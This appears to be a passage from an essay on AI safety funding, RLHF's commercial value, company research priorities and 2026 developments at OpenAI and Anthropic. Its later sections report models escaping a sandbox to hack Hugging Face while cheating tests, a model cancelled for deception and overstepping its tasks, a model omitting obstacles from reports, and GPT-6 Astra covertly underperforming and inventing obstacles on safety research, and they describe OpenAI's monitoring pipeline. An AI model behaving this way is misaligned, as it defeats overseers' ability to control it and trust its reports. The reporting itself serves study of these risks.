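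The target reflects a judgement about how serious the risks are, not how many good projects need money. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* considers the projects and argues that total funding is still too low. It says Coefficient Giving can usually offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the last ones its own main donor would fund, partly because some organisations need money from somebody other than Moskovitz and Tuna.

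Others think people are scarcer than money. The training programme now called MATS accepted about 60 of its 460 applicants for the summer of 2023. The programme cost less than $1 million, so *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* concludes that neither applicants nor money was the main limit. Experienced researchers who could supervise the newcomers were probably harder to find. More money can train more beginners, but they take years to become supervisors.

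Donors also need people to choose the grants, and perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide do this for AI safety. Muehlhauser (2026) wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Without that hire, the money would usually go unspent for another year.

A commenter who had evaluated grants for SFF found this hard to believe. He named five established organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million. He also pointed out that SFF hires people for a month or two to move millions of dollars to groups like these, and argued that either this works and Coefficient Giving could do it too, or it does harm and SFF should stop.

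Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation may still lack money because it wants other donors, its next project is less valuable than the alternatives, or nobody has had time to review it again. He added that new staff would spend much of their time working out which new organisations are needed and finding people to start them, which takes longer than judging applications. His reply answers part of the objection, but if good organisations are waiting for review, that is also a reason to review them faster.

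A typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after first talking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, the foundation approved $10 million for him to set up an institute. Its record month in August 2026 suggests that its own procedures caused some of the shortage of grantmakers. Coefficient Giving still says that a lack of staff time is the main thing preventing it from doing more, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

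Large organisations with a good record can now raise money more easily than they can hire, but an unknown researcher may still be unable to raise $30,000. Manifund reports that reviewers endorsed 91 of the 581 applications to a $1 million round run by grantmaking.ai, but the round funded only 33. At least 58 endorsed projects therefore got nothing from it. The Long-Term Future Fund, which specialised in small grants to individuals and new projects, gave $5–6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and closed in August 2026.

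Philanthropic commitments have recently grown much faster than the number of researchers, which had been rising by about 21% a year. Some of the extra money can go to higher salaries and more computing power. The rest will have to pay for people who are not yet in the field, and funders have begun to recruit them. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving handed its career-transition programme to BlueDot Impact, which offers individuals up to $200,000 to move into AI safety or biosecurity. By November BlueDot had made 95 career-transition grants, worth $5.7 million in total.

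## AI safety work that also improves the product

Donors can fund safety research that has no customers, but companies have a commercial reason to fund safety research that also makes a product easier to sell. The clearest example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI systems on people's judgements of their output. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, note that RLHF began as a safety technique. It also made language models much more helpful and became a standard part of building them.

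### How people's choices train a model

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. This makes it fluent but does not make it do what a user asks. When someone asked OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it did not answer but continued the text with plausible similar requests, such as explaining gravity to a six-year-old.

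RLHF starts with comparisons. People see two or more answers to the same request and pick the better one, which is much easier than writing a rule for what makes an answer good. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score, r. The usual formula for the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

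Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that 88% of people will choose A. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

In the last stage the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is reliable only on text similar to what people have compared. Training too hard against it therefore produces strange answers that score well by mistake. To limit this, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

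score − β × drift

Here drift measures how much more likely the answer has become than it was in the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, an answer with a score of 5 and a drift of 40 is worth 1, while one with a score of 4 and a drift of 10 is worth 3. So training favours the second answer, even though the reward model scores the first higher.

### From a backflip to ChatGPT

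Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method's best-known early demonstration in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted to train AI systems toward goals that are hard to write as a formula, because a system that pursues a badly written formula may do something nobody wanted. In one experiment, people watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and chose the clip that looked more like a backflip. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

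The researchers also found a weakness. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to put its hand between the object and the camera. The people judging the clips rewarded this because it looked like grasping.

OpenAI later applied the method to text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Long Ouyang et al., 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with the help of about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers and ranked the model's answers. People preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The extra training for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

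Some of the gains were in safety. InstructGPT invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where it was supposed to rely on a given text. It also produced less toxic language than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but more when asked to be toxic, because it was better at following instructions.

OpenAI used nearly the same method for ChatGPT in November 2022. RLHF met all the conditions that had favoured the gyrocompass. GPT-3 often failed to follow requests, which limited who could use it. Customers noticed the problem, and OpenAI could sell the improvement. Researchers could also solve the problem, because almost anyone could say which of two short answers was better.

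Training methods have changed since both papers were published. In 2026 developers still train models on preferences, but as one stage among several. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In other methods an AI model does some of the judging. In constitutional AI, for example, a model checks answers against principles that people have written. Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can mark, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests.

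### Why a successful method leaves the category

The number of preprints matching a keyword search for RLHF and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 275 in 2023 and 1,777 in 2025, a 71-fold increase in four years. A broader count of AI safety preprints grew about 11-fold over the same period, from 351 to 3,813. The RLHF search includes DPO and other newer terms and picks up papers that have little to do with safety, so the totals are less informative than the trend.

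Most people writing those papers probably do not think of themselves as safety researchers. Once every developer trains models this way, a paper on making the training cheaper, or on using it to improve a model's mathematics, is a paper about building models, and its author has no particular reason to mention safety.

This makes the field harder to measure. Counting methods after they become standard would include a lot of product development, but dropping them would remove the field's successes and leave the unsolved problems, making the field look less productive than it was. More practically, once everyone uses RLHF, fewer people may feel responsible for the cases where it fails, such as the hand in front of the camera.

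### What companies study and what they leave

Delaney and colleagues sorted by topic 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They also judged what a company could gain from each topic through its reputation, easier compliance with regulation, or a more useful product. The last column of the table summarizes their reasoning.

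| Topic | Papers | What a company gains |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | More helpful models, fewer embarrassing answers |
| Interpretability | 19 | Models that are easier to improve and explain |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Use in higher-stakes work |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Evidence for regulators and the public |
| Power-seeking | 3 | Little, and limits may make a model less useful |
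| Honesty | 3 | More dependable answers |
| Safety by design | 2 | Little until a distant pay-off |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Help with privacy law and fewer damaging leaks |
| Model organisms | 1 | Little, with some legal risk |
| Safety among interacting AI systems | 0 | Agents that cooperate better, but unclear blame for failures |
| Control | 0 | Permission to use models that might be misaligned |

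The first four topics account for 69 of the 80 papers. Model organisms are AI models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the behaviour, much as biologists study disease in mice. A company that does this research may produce evidence that its own products could be dangerous. If an accident follows, a court may be more likely to find the company negligent.

Commercial incentives only partly explain this pattern. Honest answers would be very valuable to customers, yet the companies published only three papers on honesty, though they may have left other results unpublished. They published 19 on interpretability, which has less direct commercial value. Most of these came from Anthropic, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history may explain why. Anthropic researchers also pioneered model organisms, despite the incentives the table describes. The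 search also missed some relevant work, including DeepMind's tests of how AI agents cooperate.

Researchers elsewhere have not filled all the gaps. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* counts 45 conference papers on safety among interacting systems, only nine on control and five on model organisms. The true numbers are higher, because much safety research appears only in preprints, reports and blog posts. Even so, the same topics have few papers in both counts.

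In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared research on generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) from five companies, including Meta and Microsoft, and six American universities. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers from January 2020 to March 2025 for risks that arise once people are using a system, such as misinformation, medical errors and manipulation. Only 4% of the companies' papers mentioned any of these risks, compared with 6% of the universities'.

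The companies published proportionally more on accuracy, and the universities more on misinformation. Accuracy, which includes invented facts and coding errors, was the subject of 24 of the companies' 1,527 papers (1.6%) and 28 of the universities' 3,578 (0.8%). Misinformation was the subject of 8 company papers (0.5%) and 53 university papers (1.5%). Wrong answers may lead customers to cancel their subscriptions, while misinformation mostly harms people who never paid for the model that produced it. These counts are small and come from a crude keyword search, but they are consistent with companies concentrating on harms that reach their customers.

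Some harms to customers cost the company nothing. For example, a company whose income rises with use has little reason to find out when people use its product too much. Strauss and colleagues found no papers from either group about addiction to AI systems or the relationships people form with them. *Brainrot* (2026) also describes addiction and the loss of skills as overlooked, and notes that developers generally see user engagement with a chatbot as good.

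Strauss and colleagues also blame the influence of people worried about existential risk, who direct attention to what a model might do on its own and away from everyday harm. That could explain the companies' interest in power-seeking, but not why they publish relatively more on accuracy than universities do.

None of these counts measures companies' total spending on safety. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) concluded from a rough estimate of staffing that investment in safety jobs looks like "a rounding error" compared with the money spent on making AI more powerful.

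### Investors in safety firms

Venture capitalists invest in safety where they expect it to have paying customers. Five firms received the $268 million of venture investment that the count of grants excludes, mostly since 2023, though this list is incomplete.

| Firm | Main business | Investment |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | Security for AI systems | $108.5 million |
| Goodfire | Interpretability | $50 million |
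| HiddenLayer | Security for AI systems | $50 million |
| Gray Swan | Security and testing | $40 million |
| Lakera | Security for AI systems | $20 million |

Four of the five sell security or testing, and they received over 80% of the money. A bank can lose money if an attacker tricks its chatbot into revealing customers' records, so the bank has a reason to pay for protection. Established security companies also want the technology. Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI for $634.5 million, nearly six times what the startup had raised.

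Goodfire raised $50 million in 2025, about fifty times the itemised grants for interpretability since 2005. Its investors presumably expect developers to pay for tools that help them understand their models so that they can fix and improve them. The same tools might reveal that a model is deceiving its users. But a firm that depends on sales tends to build what its customers ask for, and a developer in a hurry may not ask for a feature that could delay a release.

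These sums are tiny compared with total AI investment. OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* puts venture investment in AI firms at $258.7 billion in 2025, about a thousand times what the five safety firms raised in total over several years. Goodfire's round was still ten times the median AI deal that year. A safety firm with a product to sell can therefore raise a respectable amount, but few have done so.

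### Does safety research speed up AI?

If safety research improves the product, it may also help companies build more powerful AI sooner. The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that advances in alignment almost always have this effect. A company can sell a model that does what people want, and its engineers can use the model to write software for the next one. Interpretability helps developers understand what they are building, so they build it faster. Even a perfectly truthful model could help someone make a dangerous one by answering their questions.

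Critch does not want researchers to stop, and he thinks faster progress is sometimes safer, for example if a delay would let computing power accumulate and make a later advance more abrupt. He argues that no technical field is safe in itself, because its effect depends on who uses the results. Researchers therefore have to think about companies and governments as well as models.

RLHF supports part of this argument. Venture investment in generative AI firms rose from $2.8 billion in 2022 to $15.3 billion in 2023, after ChatGPT showed how many people would use such a product. Casper's *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* cites the 2017 RLHF work by Christiano and colleagues as an example of investments that were "doubtfully net-positive for safety at best".

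It is hard to know how much RLHF sped up AI. Language models that ignored requests were an obvious commercial problem, and several groups might have solved it within a few years, as several inventors arrived at polyphase motors. If so, the safety researchers did little to speed up AI, but they also deserve less credit for the safety gains, which would have come anyway.

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a more specific way for safety work to backfire, which it calls the dangerous valley. A developer may refuse to release a very unsafe system because its failures would be too expensive. Some safety work can make release profitable for the developer while the system is still too dangerous for everyone else.

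Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a system would earn its developer $100 million, and that a serious failure would cost the developer $200 million and other people $2 billion. The developer profits on average if the chance of failure is below 50%. Society gains only if it is below about 4.5%, since 0.045 × $2.2 billion is roughly $100 million. If safety work cuts the chance of failure from 60% to 20%, the developer will release the system, at an expected cost to other people of $400 million. Without that work, the developer would not have released it, and it would have harmed nobody. Better brakes similarly let railroads choose between running trains more safely and running them faster.

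Law can close the valley by making the developer pay for the harm or by blocking the release until the risk is low enough. More safety research can also close it if the research continues after the product becomes profitable, but by then the developer has less reason of its own to fund it.

The goal of the training also matters. Guest and colleagues recount how OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible and only later to refuse harmful requests. When a tester of the early version posed as a radical who wanted to slow down AI, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. OpenAI never meant to release that version. RLHF had made the model obedient, and OpenAI had to use RLHF again, with different judgements, to make it less dangerous.

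### When a safety score measures ability

Critch's argument is about how people use safety research. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether the tests researchers use to track safety measure anything besides how capable a model is. If they do not, a company can train a larger model, get better scores and present the result as progress on safety, which is the safetywashing of the title.

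The researchers took 26 language models trained for conversation and combined each model's results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score. They chose the combination that captured the most variation between models, about 71%. Then they ranked the models by capability and by each safety test and measured how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. On every safety test, a higher score means a safer model.

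| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Correct answers about long texts, used in oversight experiments | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral rules | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
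| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user wants | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By that standard, MT-Bench, a common measure of how well a model matches people's preferences, counts as a capability test. About half the safety tests in the study correlated strongly with capability. More capable models did worse on the tests at the bottom of the table. They were more likely to flatter users and contained more knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

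Ability alone accounts for much of the score, so the most capable models did not score well only because their developers had also done the most safety training. Among models without the extra conversational training, capability still had a 64.2% correlation with MT-Bench scores, and some of the best of these models beat many of the chat models.

The study is stronger evidence against the tests than against the research. A correlation across different models cannot show whether a particular method makes a given model safer. Ren and colleagues give the example of calibration, or expressing the right amount of confidence. The Brier score, a common measure, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy across models, so it is a poor way to rank them. It can still help compare two calibration methods on the same model.

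A high correlation also does not mean that making models larger will be enough to solve the problem. TruthfulQA uses questions whose answers people already know, so it does not test whether a model misleads people on questions they cannot check. Ren and colleagues accept that if such cases persist in more capable models, current alignment tests do not capture them. A low correlation is limited evidence too, because a badly designed test may also produce one. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current models.

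They advise working on problems that greater ability will not fix. This is sensible to the extent that the tests let anyone identify those problems. Guest and colleagues similarly recommend that governments and foundations look for research that reduces large risks by a lot relative to how much it improves the product, because companies already have reason to pay for the rest.

A safety gain still has value when it is commercially useful. An AI agent that stops deleting its users' files is safer, whatever its developer earns from the change. It is harder to judge whether the gain outweighs the danger that comes with more use and faster progress. Guest and colleagues list several ways alignment work could do harm, but they still expect it to be very beneficial if funders take precautions.

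### Which problems have buyers

Training models to follow instructions has been the most profitable safety work, because every user notices when a model ignores a request. Work on reliability is also profitable, and increasingly so as people give AI systems tasks in which mistakes are expensive. Security has the clearest market of its own, since some firms sell only security and larger companies are willing to buy those firms. In these areas safety acts like a complement to capability, and a lag in safety attracts investment much as the cost of copper did.

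Few customers will pay to prevent harm to strangers, or to find out whether a model they are happy with could turn dangerous later. Preventing failures that arise between several companies' AI systems is even harder to sell, because each company can blame the others. Control could find buyers if it let companies deploy models they would otherwise consider too risky. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to adopt it if outside researchers showed that it worked, which leaves foundations and governments to fund that research.

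Oversight of work that people cannot easily check may be the most important uncertain case. RLHF depends on people recognising better answers, which gets harder as AI systems take on tasks beyond their evaluators' knowledge. If poor feedback starts to hold back their models, developers will want better methods, and the lag would then be a reverse salient in Hughes's sense. But a wrong answer that looks right can earn as much approval as a correct one. Until the mistakes are discovered, the developer will not see the problem in its sales or feedback data.

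## AI companies: promised compute, delayed releases and changed commitments

OpenAI promised to work on this kind of oversight long before poor feedback could hurt its sales. In July 2023 it set up a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems more intelligent than the people in charge of them. It promised the team 20% of the compute (computing power) it had obtained by then, to be used over four years. OpenAI closed the team after ten months, and people familiar with its work said it had never received anything close to the promised share.

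### The Superalignment team

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a researcher there, led the team. OpenAI announced the team would try to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use large amounts of compute to expand that research. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, as people would have to supervise a system more intelligent than themselves.

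For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about six people who knew the team's work. They said OpenAI gave the team far less than 20% in its quarterly budgets, and senior staff routinely rejected the team's requests for extra chips between budgets. One said the shortage had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas.

The promise was ambiguous. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it would get 20% each year, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. The promised share was also of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company kept acquiring more. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and the amount doubled every year, for a total of 1,500 over four years. Five units a year would total 20, or 1.3% of the compute over four years. Even 20 units a year would be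 about 5%.

Five of the sources said the team's access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever never returned to work, so the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its budget. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. In May 2024 OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure, and Leike resigned two days later. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then closed the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other jobs in the company.

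OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike and wrote that safety work had to match the stakes of each new model. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing, which Kahn took to mean more work on models in development and less on theories about future ones. This focus is defensible because researchers can check a method on a model they already have. Their reply did not explain what had happened to the promised compute.

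Kahn's sources were anonymous, mostly because they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company, and the article does not state how much compute the team received. Still, the sources agreed with one another and with Leike, which is good evidence that it was much less than a fifth. On the loosest reading, the promise allowed OpenAI to supply most of the compute in the fourth year, but the team no longer existed by then.

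In 2023 OpenAI could train and sell models without knowing how to control a superintelligent system. Research on that problem used compute that could have gone to products, and the team had to compete for that compute every quarter, much as reactor safety had competed with the breeder reactor for the Atomic Energy Commission's money. Testing also came under pressure. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to assess its models.

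### Unsafe models interrupt OpenAI's work

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI had a more immediate reason to care about safety, because staff trying out a model built for long tasks had seen new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused access to the model and used the failures to design new tests.

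In July, OpenAI models being tested on their hacking skills escaped from their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*, describes the attack as an attempt to cheat on the tests. On 7 August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, an unreleased model, had critical hacking abilities.

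"Critical" is the highest level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. For hacking, it means a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a model at the level below, and at the critical level it must also have them during development. A shortage of safeguards could therefore stop OpenAI from training Astra, even if the company had no plans to sell it.

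OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face breach, the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, put its largest planned training run on hold, and paused many Astra experiments until staff could move them to more secure systems. Mia Glaese, who led safety work there, said OpenAI was "very far from everything running back to normal". But product work and most research continued, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September.

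Its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October, but on 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its assigned tasks without checking back for directions. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that people had expected the model to be much better at working without human help.

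Those failings would also have bothered customers, who need to know that an AI agent left to work alone will stay within its instructions and report honestly on what it did. The case therefore shows that OpenAI will give up a release over a danger that also makes the product worse. It is weaker evidence about dangers that would harm only people who aren't customers.

The gap in OpenAI's schedule was also short, as GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, about seven weeks after the cancellation. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but that in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. OpenAI may have required the new model to be roughly as well aligned as the one it was already selling. That would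 be a useful minimum, but it would not close the gap between safety and capability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, acknowledges that the company's stricter requirements are slowing releases.

### Did resources move to safety?

A company can delay a model without doing more safety research, for example by retraining it and hoping for better results. The best evidence that resources moved is Altman's statement to *Time*, reported in The Deep View's *OpenAI slows the frontier to regain control*, that the August slowdown had redirected a significant amount of compute and many researchers to alignment research and monitoring. He gave no figures there, and he had an obvious interest in making the response look serious.

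OpenAI says its staff separated risky experiments from the internet and from one another, and tested the barriers with simulated attacks. For alignment, they improved reward models to detect unsafe behaviour and trained models to be more honest about their actions and limitations. Safety and alignment experiments were the first that staff moved to the new secure systems. The company says the security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

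Monitoring is the only cost OpenAI has quantified. Detectors check a model's internal activity at every token (a small piece of text) and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's reasoning and tool use. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI has expanded its internal monitoring since outside researchers reviewed it.

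OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as running the models being monitored. The 20% in its Superalignment promise referred instead to the company's total compute. If monitored work used a tenth of OpenAI's compute, monitoring would add 2% to the company's needs, and if it used half, monitoring would add 10%. OpenAI did not say what share it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The spending goes mostly to running safeguards, so it is better evidence of their adoption than of research investment.

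The Hugging Face investigation also needed compute. Experts told Fortune (2026) that this probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which OpenAI spent within weeks of a single incident. The upper estimate is more than the $10 million in grants that the company had offered safety researchers in 2023.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's safety staff grew after the slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists recent departures, including the head of safety systems, the head of ethics and a former leader of its safety teams. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left without the pause. If he is right, a company can have a reason to invest in safety that is unrelated to customers, because the people who build its models may otherwise leave.

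OpenAI probably moved substantial resources, since it described work it had already done and gave up training time to do it. This is much closer to Hughes's pattern than the Superalignment promise was. The lag had stopped work that OpenAI, as the system builder, wanted to finish, and engineers had specific problems to solve. Much of the effort went into the containment and monitoring OpenAI needed to resume training. The Superalignment team's problem was more distant, and it is unclear how much of the new research addressed it.

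### Fixing the model or changing the rule

A model that fails a safety test can pass the next time because researchers have improved it or because the company has changed the passing mark. Either change removes the obstacle to release, but only the first requires research. In Hughes's example of copper, Edison could not lower the price by changing a rule. Legal requirements have been more flexible than that. Congress postponed its deadlines for cleaner cars, and the government gave railroads extra time to fit couplers and brakes.

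AI companies have even more freedom when they write the rules themselves. Fortune (2025) reported that the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A group of OpenAI leaders advises on the safeguards a model needs, but the company's leadership can reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

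In August 2026 OpenAI began rewriting the framework while the existing version was holding up Astra. The timing looks suspicious, but there was also a good reason for the rewrite. Much of the document dated from 2023 and was written with hypothetical models in mind, and its rules did not fully cover the failures that had since appeared in training.

One early result was a proposal for stricter rules. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day it confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an organised argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration and says it is still working on a framework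 for such practices.

Outsiders could judge a company's revised rules by applying the old and new versions to the same model. If an unchanged model fails the old rules but passes the new ones, the company should have to explain why the old rules were wrong. Outsiders would need the model's test results as well as both sets of rules, and a company may not want to publish results that make its model look dangerous.

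### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Anthropic "dialed back that language".

Anthropic cited competition as its reason, arguing that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. In a later essay on self-improving AI, it said that a pause would have to be industry-wide and international to keep one laboratory from overtaking the others, according to The Deep View. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, has similarly said that slowing down voluntarily "worsens your positioning in the race".

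The railroads had a similar problem with couplers, because the first company to pay for them gained little. But an AI developer that pauses may gain more than the first railroad did, because a dangerous model can attack its own developer's systems as well as other people's. OpenAI's experience also suggests that a developer can withstand a short pause. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks and cancelled a model, but still released a new flagship that autumn. A year-long pause would be a much harder test of Anthropic's argument.

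Days before OpenAI described its slowdown in August, Anthropic published a 186-page report and said that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary if it followed the report's safeguards. Axios called this a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more publicly cautious of the two. Anthropic replied that its commitment to developing AI safely had not changed and that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that had made OpenAI stop. That may be true. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to other systems during testing, but Axios reports that someone had accidentally given them an internet connection and that they had not escaped a sandbox.

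Critics were not persuaded, and in November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. Within a week, the statement had more than 1,000 signatures, from both safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster.

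The number of signatures does not show that the old commitment would have worked. But the critics have a good point about its purpose. A promise to pause matters most when pausing is expensive, which is also when a company most wants to be released from it. The promise also gave Anthropic a reason to invest in research, because missing safeguards could stop its next model, so anyone at the company who wanted that model also needed the safeguards. Without the promise, Anthropic has to rely more on its staff's concern about the danger and on pressure from customers and governments.

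A rule for every developer would address the objection about competitors. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google signed a letter asking government and industry to work together to control the pace of automating AI development. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. But as with couplers, companies that agree on a standard may each still wait for the others to pay for it.

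### Worse work on safety

AI systems now do much of the research at these companies. According to Constantin's *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (2026), OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its agents did 3.1 workdays of research for every day its human researchers worked. This could help safety research catch up, as the Superalignment team had hoped, because a small team could direct many agents. But the agents would have to be as good at safety research as at capabilities research.

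*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) describes how OpenAI staff saw the company's GPT-6 Astra model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles when they gave it safety research to do. They then tested it on matched coding tasks with different stated purposes. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was framed as capability research and about 10% when it was framed as safety research. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had essentially no gap.

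The drop was associated with ethical doubts that the model expressed. Some safety research looks harmful out of context, such as training a model to evade monitors so that researchers can build better monitors. OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. Instead, the model did poor work without saying so, and the company's monitors mostly missed it. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

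This matters more as AI does more of the work, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an agent's workday is worth as much as a person's on capability research, but only 10/16 (62.5%) as much on safety. With 3.1 agent-days for each human day, a capability team gets 4.1 days of work while a safety team gets about 2.9, or 28% less. With ten agent-days, the safety team gets 34% less. The shortfall approaches 37.5% as the human share shrinks. A company could make up for it by giving safety teams 1.6 times as many agents, but only if it knew about the shortfall.

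These figures rely on the number of items completed on coding tasks, which is an imperfect measure of research progress. They also assume that the result applies to all safety research, which it probably does not. Work that raises no ethical doubts, such as making a model's answers more accurate, may not suffer at all. The worst effects would then be on topics like control and model organisms, where researchers deliberately build or imitate dangerous models. Companies had published very little on those topics even when people did all the work.

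Poor work that goes unnoticed can also do more damage than slow work. If an agent abandons a working method and reports that the method failed, researchers may give up on a good idea. They can catch this by repeating some experiments themselves or by giving the same task to several models, though both use time and compute that the agents were supposed to save.

OpenAI has less commercial reason to fix this fault than most other faults. Customers will complain if an agent invents obstacles, but very few of them do safety research, so a model could be excellent at everything they pay for and still have this gap. OpenAI still looked for the problem and published it. Other developers' models may have similar gaps, and customer complaints are unlikely to reveal them.

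### What companies disclose

OpenAI's two figures of 20% do not show how much it spends on safety. The first was a promise, and the second is the computing used by one safeguard as a share of an unknown amount. OpenAI has said it will not pass the monitoring cost on to customers, so its safety spending cannot be worked out from its prices either.

Investors can now see more of Anthropic's finances in a securities filing from November. Based on that filing, Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports quarterly revenue of $17 billion, a quarterly operating loss of $567 million, and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. These totals do not separate safety research from other spending, and the same chips might be used both to train a new model and to test its safeguards.

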